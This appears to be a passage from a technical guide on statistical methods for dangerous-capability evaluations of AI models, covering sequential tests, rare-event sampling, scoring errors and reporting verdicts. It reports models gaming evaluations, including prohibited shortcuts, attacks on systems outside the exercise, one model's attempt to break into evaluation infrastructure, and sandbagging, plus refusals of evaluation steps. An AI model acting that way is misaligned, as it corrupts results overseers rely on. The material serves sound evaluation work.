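Wald's original test requires the investigator to name a particular raised risk. The Datalink's version, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), uses whichever raised risk best fits the data so far. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the score as

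score = μ − c + c · ln(c/μ)

Here c is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected if the vaccine adds no risk. The score counts only when c is larger than μ. Surveillance ends with a signal if the score reaches a critical value, or without a signal if μ reaches a preset maximum. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes how investigators compute the critical value beforehand from the permitted false-alarm probability, the number of looks and the expected sample size at each look.

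An evaluator can use the same test to decide whether a rare behaviour is too common. If the tolerable rate is one in 100,000 and the evaluator makes at most 100,000 attempts, μ is n/100,000 and its maximum is 1. Kulldorff and Silva's critical value for a 5% false-alarm probability is then 2.854. The evaluator concludes that the behaviour is too common after one occurrence in about the first 2,200 attempts, two in the first 19,500, three in the first 50,400 or four in the first 90,400.

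One early occurrence is weak evidence, so Kulldorff and Silva also calculated critical values for tests that require a minimum number of cases. Requiring three lowers the critical value here to 1.774, so three occurrences in the first 79,700 attempts are enough to raise an alarm. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the chance of a miss falls from 1.3% to 0.7%, but the alarm comes after an average of 30,000 attempts instead of 22,000. When the increase in risk is smaller, a minimum can improve both detection and speed. In a longer surveillance of a vaccine that doubles the risk, requiring three cases raised the chance of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortened the average time to a signal by about 5%. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six cases, but this would make little sense for a behaviour so serious that one verified instance is enough to act on.

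MaxSPRT cannot stop early to conclude that a behaviour is absent. Kulldorff and Silva explain that, in surveillance, continuing to monitor a harmless product takes few resources, while a delayed signal exposes the whole population to the risk. Those priorities suit a model already in use. Before release, when every attempt uses some of the evaluator's compute budget, a plan that can stop early for "absent" is usually better.

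Surveillance also depends on knowing the background rate. When the Datalink's developers tried their system on two whooping cough vaccines, the older one appeared to carry a lower risk of seizures, contrary to earlier studies. They found that recorded seizure rates had changed over time, probably because data collection had improved. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) points out another assumption, that data used in one test don't change before the next. An evaluator would violate this assumption by rescoring old transcripts with a better classifier midway through the evaluation.

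### Forecasting from the worst queries

When direct sampling would take too much compute, the evaluator can try to predict rare failures from a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to the query shows the behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities account for much of the risk.

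The forecast relies on a regularity in these largest values. With p as the elicitation probability, Jones and colleagues give each query the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The Gumbel-tail method, named after a standard distribution for maxima, fits that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. In practice, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.61 and the test has 1,000 queries.

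| Queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 7.39 | 0.06% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.48 | 1.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.72 | 6.6% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.65 | 19% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions (before safety training). To avoid sampling each query thousands of times, they computed the exact probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones.

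The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

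The probability of one exact answer is also a poor proxy for the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled each query at least 100 times and checked the answers for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Evaluators can use forecasts like these to decide where to look, but not to support a verdict of "absent". A method that underestimates a third of the time can't meet a 5% limit on misses, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts come without uncertainty estimates. They also depend on future queries resembling those in the test, but attackers adapt their queries to the model's behaviour.

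### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much an evaluation can miss by checking only one answer. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful queries, without any jailbreak. The table compares each model's most predictable answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

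| Model | Queries with a harmful first answer | Queries with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be scoring errors, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one hit on 63% of queries.

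To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. The evaluator draws answers from a proposal, which is a version of the model that fails more often, and corrects for the difference. Each harmful answer counts not as 1 but as its weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the proposal

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers, and the proposal makes every harmful answer exactly 1,000 times more likely. About 50 of 500 answers sampled from the proposal are then harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about 556,000 answers for the same precision. A direct sample of 500 answers would contain no failures 95% of the time.

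Angell and colleagues generated their proposals by activation steering. They recorded the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations as the model wrote. Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but they may be unlike the ones the original model would give, which makes the weights very uneven. To limit this, they blended the steered model's token probabilities with the original's and switched back to the original model partway through the answer. If the original makes up half the blend and the switch comes after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the switch comes after 20 tokens, the limit is about a million.

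The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues could check this only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, because they had 10,000 direct samples per query. The method needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated rate on one question about spreading xenophobia was below one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst of 25 paraphrases. Even a perfect estimate for one query is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate for another.

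### Methods that followed in 2026

Steering needs examples of the failure, which may not exist if the failure is rare enough. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train the proposal to increase a related signal. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and deletes data, for example, the signal could be the probability of the delete command. A penalty keeps the proposal's token probabilities close to the original model's, and the strength of the penalty changes during training as the importance weights become more or less even.

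Most tests of the method estimated the probability that a particular word appears in an output of up to 50 tokens, because the true probability could be calculated precisely. For events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method used over 800 times less compute than direct sampling on average, including training. With 128 answers per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability. Training makes the method wasteful for more common events. For three words appearing in a set order, which had a probability of 0.26%, it used about 59 times as much compute as direct sampling.

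Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method samples from the original model, so it needs no proposal. The model writes many answers at once, each starting with an equal share of the total weight. At intervals, the method groups similar unfinished answers and gives each group about the same number of continuations. It may replace an answer in a small group with ten copies, each carrying a tenth of the original weight. In a crowded group, it drops some answers and transfers their weight to those that remain. The method therefore samples rare kinds of answers more often without changing the average result.

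The best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling at estimating the probability that a children's story turns toxic, whose true value is about one in 80,000. Its estimates were accurate on average over 40 runs, but their standard deviation was larger than the probability itself, so a single run could easily be far off. Grouping answers only by how toxic they already were did worse than direct sampling. On harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, the ensemble's errors were 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method, though with only five runs each.

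*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) works with the model's internal activations instead of its text. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing a target token, varies them, and repeats until some produce it. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so keeping 10% at each of nine stages gives one in a billion. But the activations it finds may not correspond to any real input, and the method depends on a fitted curve for how activations vary. Parulekar and Liu describe it as "not a formal safety-certification method".

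They also show that the best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. Their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were weighted equally. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm should prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

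| Method | What it needs | Where tested | Rarest events with a reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights, examples of failures | Five models, single answers | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights, training, a related signal | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, up to 50 tokens | About 1 in a billion |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activations, a score for unfinished answers | A 33-million-parameter story model, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | About 1 in 80,000 |
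| Activation sampling (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations, a fitted curve | Models with one to four layers, single tokens | About 1 in a billion |

None of these studies covers anything like a long cyberattack. An answer's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token, so small differences between the original model and the proposal compound. If their probabilities differ by 1% per token in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. For attempts that use millions of tokens, direct sampling is still the only tested option.

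### Stopping with weighted samples

If a proposal made every failure exactly 1,000 times likelier, the earlier stopping rules would apply unchanged. Rates of one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 would become 1% and 10%, the tolerable and dangerous rates in the running example, and the evaluator could use the 81-attempt plan to decide between them. Real proposals, however, make some failures much likelier than others, and the evaluator can't see the failures a proposal misses.

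Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in 20,000, for a total of one in 10,000. The proposal makes the first 1,000 times more likely and the second 1,000 times less likely. In 500 answers, the evaluator sees about 25 failures of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.001, and estimates a total rate of one in 20,000. The 95% interval, about 0.003% to 0.007%, excludes the true rate of 0.01%. A precision rule would stop sampling there, and optstop's safeguard for low rates wouldn't help because the data contain no failures of the second kind.

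The second kind of failure would appear in about one evaluation in 40,000. Its weight of 1,000 would push the estimated failure rate to 200%. The method is right on average only because this impossible result balances the many slight underestimates. An evaluator who stops when the estimate has settled will nearly always stop before sampling a failure with a large weight.

The usual warning sign is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted failures that would be as informative:

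effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With 25 equal weights, the effective sample size is 25. If one weight is 100 times as large as each of the others, it falls to 1.5, and the evaluator should not trust the estimate. But a high effective sample size does not guarantee a reliable estimate. It is 25, the maximum, in the two-way example, and Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high while the proposal distribution misses whole groups of failures.

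A run with no failures is even easier to misread. In Liu and colleagues' tests, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, another method that steers sampling towards failures, found none in any of five runs on a query with a true failure rate of 0.25%. A single run of direct sampling with the same budget of 1,024 answers would have had only an 8% chance of finding none.

The rule of three still works if the evaluator knows the largest weight a failure could have. Suppose half the answers come from the original model and half from the proposal, and the evaluator weights them all against this mixture. No weight can then exceed 2, because the mixture produces every answer at least half as often as the original model does. If n answers include no failures, the 95% limit on the original model's failure rate is 2 × 3/n = 6/n. The n/2 answers from the original model alone would give the same limit. The proposal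 lowers this limit only if the evaluator can show that it makes every possible failure more likely, and none of these methods provides a way to show this.

A verdict of "present" is easier to support, because the evaluator knows the weight of every failure they have actually seen. They can bet against the tolerable rate, p0, by staking 1/11 of their money on each answer. A harmless answer multiplies the money by 10/11, and a harmful one multiplies it by

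10/11 + (1/11) · (weight / p0)

If the failure rate is exactly p0, the average multiplier is 1 however uneven the weights are, so the chance of a false alarm from reaching $20 is still at most 5%. With p0 at one in 100,000 and a weight of 0.001, a failure multiplies the money by 10, as in the running example. With a good proposal, the evaluator can therefore establish in a few dozen answers what would take tens of thousands by direct sampling. The evaluator can also change the proposal between answers.

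To report a behaviour as "absent", the evaluator should fix the number of proposal answers in advance instead of stopping when the estimate looks stable. Answers used to train or choose the proposal shouldn't count, and Yang and colleagues draw fresh ones for the final estimate. Building several proposals in different ways also helps, since a failure that one rarely produces may be common under another. The definition of failure must also stay fixed. When Liu and colleagues widened theirs after sampling, the estimates from reused proposal answers were about 60% too low, while the weighted ensemble's estimates stayed accurate.

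The evaluator should also reserve part of the budget for direct sampling and report the upper limit from those samples separately. Suppose 10,000 direct answers contain no failures, and the estimated failure rate from the proposals is one in 50,000. The direct answers rule out only rates above 0.03%, so a dangerous rate of one in 10,000 is "not ruled out", even though the estimate is five times lower.

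## Checking the rule and reporting the verdict

Before using a stopping rule, the evaluator should test it on simulated evaluations. A program replaces each attempt with a random draw that succeeds with probability p, continues until the rule ends the evaluation, and repeats the simulation thousands of times. The evaluator runs this with p set to zero, the tolerable rate, the dangerous rate, and a rate between the last two, and records the verdict and number of attempts for each simulated evaluation.

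The next table shows the results to expect from a large simulation of one plan for the running example. Under this plan, the verdict is "present" at the third success and "absent" after either 59 straight failures or 82 attempts with fewer than three successes.

| True success rate | "Present" | "Absent" | Average attempts | Evaluations that use all 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 59 | 0% |
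| 1% | 4.9% | 95.1% | 68 | 40% |
| 4% | 64% | 36% | 59 | 28% |
| 10% | 99.0% | 0.99% | 30 | 0.9% |

The 0% row tests the code, because any "present" verdict there means a bug. The last column shows how much compute to reserve.

A faulty rule can look acceptable in a small simulation. With 1,000 simulated evaluations, a rule that misses 1% of dangerous models will usually appear to miss between 0.4% and 1.6%. With 100,000, the range narrows to 0.94% to 1.06%. For simple counts of successes, an exact calculation avoids this noise, but a simulation can include complications such as crashed runs and scoring mistakes. The simulation should use the same code as the real evaluation. It should also give parallel attempts realistic finishing times, to check that the code counts them in launch order. Evaluators can then test the rule on real attempts in shadow mode.

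A rule that passes these tests can still fail if the real attempts don't behave like the simulated ones.

### Scoring errors

A scorer can pass a failed attempt or overlook a successful one. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it recognises, and its specificity is the share of failures it correctly rejects. The stopping rule acts on the counted success rate, which is

counted rate = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

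Small scoring errors matter when successes are rare. In the fixed 81-attempt plan, if the true success rate is 1%, a scorer that counts 0.5% of failures as successes raises the counted rate to about 1.5% and false alarms from 4.8% to 12%. If the true rate is 10%, a scorer that overlooks a fifth of successes lowers the counted rate to 8% and raises misses from 1.0% to 3.8%.

If the evaluator knows both error rates, they can design the plan around the counted rates. With both faults at once, the tolerable and dangerous rates become about 1.3% and 8.45%, and the smallest fixed plan that meets the original limits takes 134 attempts and requires five successes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the reverse formula for estimating the true rate:

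p = (counted rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The scorer's error rates are hard to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that it wrongly passes at most 0.5% of failures would take 598 hand-checked failures with no wrong passes. Inspecting the successes is much easier, because the plan requires only three for a verdict of "present".

Overlooked successes are harder to find because the scorer records them as failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges for agents that handle transactions, warns that a judge's count of zero can't put an upper bound on the true rate without independent human checks. If a scorer recognised only a fifth of successes in the running example, the 81-attempt plan would miss a model with a 10% success rate 78% of the time.

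Sometimes a model fails because the task is broken. After Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its command-line tasks, models solved several that none had solved before. Running a known correct solution through the task before the evaluation can catch such faults. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of low scores, including a scoring bug that led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failures.

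The evaluator should therefore also read a sample of failed runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, and cases where the model failed an easy task but solved a harder one. In the paper's example, a model scored unexpectedly low on hacking exercises. The transcripts showed that it had sometimes declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found only some of these refusals, because models phrased them in many ways.

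### Prohibited shortcuts

Even a correctly scored success may not demonstrate the capability, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that all five models it examined sometimes tried prohibited shortcuts in its cyber evaluations without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more.

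The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the evaluation software for answers. One model faced a task that a configuration error had made impossible. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts, and treats the rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models about their shortcuts was unreliable, since they described them as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was little better, as Claude Opus 4.7 had written none for the prohibited action in 87% of cases.

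These are rates of attempted cheating, and most of those attempts may fail. But suppose a model without the capability tries a shortcut in 10% of runs, and a tenth of those shortcuts work unnoticed. Its counted success rate then rises from 1% to 2%, which raises the 81-attempt plan's false alarm rate from 4.8% to 22%.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that models had passed tasks by taking shortcuts. GPT-5 and o3 had copied answers to hacking exercises from online walkthroughs. In a task that required exploiting a particular software flaw to freeze a server, GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data, and the automatic scorer counted the attempt as a success.

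A person should therefore inspect every success before adding it to the running total. This matters most for the third success, which would end the evaluation. If the reviewer rejects it, sampling continues. The reviewer shouldn't know whether a success would settle the verdict. Successes that took suspiciously few steps deserve particular attention. CAISI found that AI reviewers were more reliable when they had the intended solution to compare with.

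The evaluator must also decide in advance how to count runs in which the model takes a shortcut. CAISI suggests marking them as failures, which prevents false alarms but can cause misses. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed in 10% of runs, but takes a shortcut in 14% of them. Counting those runs as failures lowers its measured success rate to 8.6% and raises the chance of a miss from 0.98% to 2.6%.

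A model that takes a shortcut may still be able to do the task without it. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor blocked the sources of these answers, the score fell only from 87% to 73%, so the model could solve many of the same problems itself. For a verdict of "absent", it is better to close the loophole and replace every run that used it, successful or not.

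How evaluators score runs in which the model cheated can greatly change the result. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it left them out (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

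### Attempts at the same task

The claim in the running example is about one task, so 81 attempts at that task are the right sample. If the claim were about network attacks in general, 81 attempts at three tasks would be much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 81 tasks.

Suppose a model always solves 10% of the possible tasks and never solves the rest. An evaluator who picks three tasks at random and runs each 27 times will see only failures 0.9³ = 73% of the time. With 81 different tasks, this would happen 0.02% of the time.

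Most cases are less extreme. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. With m attempts per task, the design effect is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. It is roughly the number of independent attempts that would estimate the average as precisely. With three tasks, 27 attempts per task and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 26 × 0.2 = 6.2, so the 81 attempts are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. More attempts at the same tasks add little, because repeats of one item can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent observations (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, 2025). Here the limit is five per task, or 15 in total.

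Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore provided only as much information as 407 independent answers would have.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that the effective sample size is an approximation and shouldn't be used in an exact binomial calculation. The beta-binomial distribution is a better choice because it lets the success rate vary between tasks. With an average success rate of 10% and ρ = 0.2, it gives a 7% chance that all 81 attempts at three tasks fail, whereas the binomial formula with 13 attempts gives 25%. The chance of fewer than three successes, which the fixed plan would report as "absent", is 22%, compared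 with 0.98% if all 81 attempts were independent.

Successes concentrated on a few tasks are the usual sign of this problem, but three tasks are too few to estimate ρ. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions, also need many groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50. An evaluator with only three tasks should limit the claim to those three.

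### Changes during the run

A model's success rate can change during an evaluation if the provider updates the model, moves it to different hardware or serves a compressed version. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all settings. It also recommends comparing early results with published scores to check that the model is running properly.

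Computing resources also affect scores. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran the same benchmark on six hardware configurations and found a gap of 6 percentage points between the best and worst resourced. Moderate extra capacity mainly prevented crashes, but larger amounts helped models solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

A change in the model or its setup is hard to detect from the results when successes are rare. If three of 81 attempts succeed, there is a 12% chance that all three fall in the last 40 even if nothing has changed. A better check is to run an easier reference task throughout the evaluation, one that the model solves about half the time, because a change in the success rate on that task shows up much sooner. If the model or its setup changes, the evaluator should start a new count.

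Crashed runs are another problem because the evaluator has to decide which ones to leave out. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one coding benchmark because of infrastructure trouble. The 23 missing problems could have changed the score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

Replacing crashed runs does no harm if they crash at random, but long runs may be more likely both to crash and to succeed. A person who knows the score may also find reasons to discard an inconvenient result. An evaluator who could always discard one success would in effect raise the threshold from three to four, and the chance of a miss would rise from 0.98% to 3.3%. Someone who can't see the score should therefore decide which runs to exclude, using written criteria. The evaluator can then check whether the verdict depends on the missing data by computing it twice,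 counting the excluded runs first as failures and then as successes.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model may perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 reasoned that it should answer some science questions wrongly because a high score would bring a penalty.

Extra attempts are of little use against this. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of withholding the capability throughout an evaluation. The 81-attempt plan then misses it with probability

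0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0098 = 10.9%

A million attempts would still miss it 10% of the time. Kaur makes the same point using information theory. If a model chooses one strategy when it detects a test, every result depends on that choice, and combining more results can't reveal more than the strategy itself reveals.

The evaluator therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. One source is further training on similar tasks. A sudden large improvement after little training suggests the model already had the ability. Evaluators can also test versions without safety training, study the model's internal activations, and look for odd patterns such as failing easy steps after completing hard ones. Signs that the model has recognised the test belong in the report, but the International Network warns that the absence of such signs doesn't show the model was unaware. For its evaluation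 of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also had access to the model's raw reasoning and to information about misbehaviour inside OpenAI.

These methods also need testing, and Kaur recommends using a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. If a procedure detects the capability in 90% of models that have it and falsely reports it in 10% of models that lack it, a negative result divides the odds that a model has the capability by nine. If the false positive rate is 85%, a negative result divides those odds by only 1.5. The most relevant control is a model that tries to hide its ability, because a procedure that works on a cooperative model may fail on one that is sandbagging.

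### What to report

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Without those counts and the stopping rule, a reader can't work out what a verdict means. The next table is a template, filled in for an invented evaluation that used the 82-attempt plan.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's success rate at the simulated intrusion is below 10% |
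| Tolerable and dangerous rates | 1% and 10% |
| Permitted errors | 5% false alarms, 1% misses |
| Elicitation | Model version, prompt, tools, any extra training, and alternatives tried |
| Token cap | 100 million per attempt |
| Rule and looks | Look after every attempt. "Present" at the third success, "absent" after 59 straight failures or fewer than three successes in 82 attempts |
| Attempts used | 59, with no successes |
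| Reason for stopping | The results reached the boundary for "absent" |
| Adjusted interval | 0% to 7.5% at 99% confidence |
| Scoring checks | A known solution passed, and reviewers read 20 failed runs |
| Exclusions | One server fault before the model's first action, with the attempt rerun under the same number |

The evaluator should fill in the first six rows and the criteria for exclusions before the first attempt, and preferably publish them. The evaluator should also define "attempt". Kaur cites a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful answer. Readers can't calculate what fraction of the answers were harmful, because the report counted prompts instead of answers.

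An adjusted interval contains the success rates that remain plausible given the stopping rule the evaluator followed. After 59 straight failures, the upper limit u solves (1 − u)⁵⁹ = 0.01, as it would for a fixed sample of 59. If the evaluation had instead ended with two successes in 82 attempts, the ordinary limit would be 9.86% and the adjusted limit 9.98%, because the adjusted limit accounts for the possibility of stopping early at 59 attempts. If sampling stops on a success, the estimated rate also needs the correction described earlier for pass@k.

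For the evaluation in the table, the verdict could read: "The capability is absent at the stated threshold. The model failed all 59 attempts with this setup and a cap of 100 million tokens. The stopping rule gives this verdict less than 1% of the time if the true success rate is 10% or higher." This wording limits the claim to the threshold, setup and cap, so a reader who doubts that the elicitation was good enough knows what to challenge.

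### Why "undecided" must be a permitted verdict

Suppose the compute runs out after 40 attempts with one success. The report could read: "The verdict is undecided, meaning that the results don't rule out the dangerous success rate of 10%. The evaluation ended after 40 of a maximum of 82 attempts because the budget ran out. One attempt succeeded, so success rates up to 15.5% remain plausible at 99% confidence."

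An evaluator forced to choose between "present" and "absent" at that point would break one of the error limits. Declaring "absent" whenever 40 attempts produce fewer than three successes has a 22% chance of missing a model with a 10% success rate. The earliest possible verdict of "absent" comes at attempt 59, so declaring "present" whenever the plan is unfinished would be wrong about every harmless model. An evaluator who can't report "undecided" is also under pressure to change the threshold or discard awkward runs until the results fit a verdict.

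Evaluators also need the verdict when they have plenty of data but are unsure what it means, as with METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model probably wasn't far beyond the state of the art. It presented this as a separate judgement, so readers can accept or reject it without mistaking it for a result of the time-horizon test.

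An "undecided" verdict doesn't mean that the capability is probably absent or that the evaluation was wasted. In the example with 40 attempts, the budget ran out for reasons unrelated to the results. If more compute becomes available and the model and setup haven't changed, the evaluator can resume at attempt 41 under the original rule, and both error limits will still hold.
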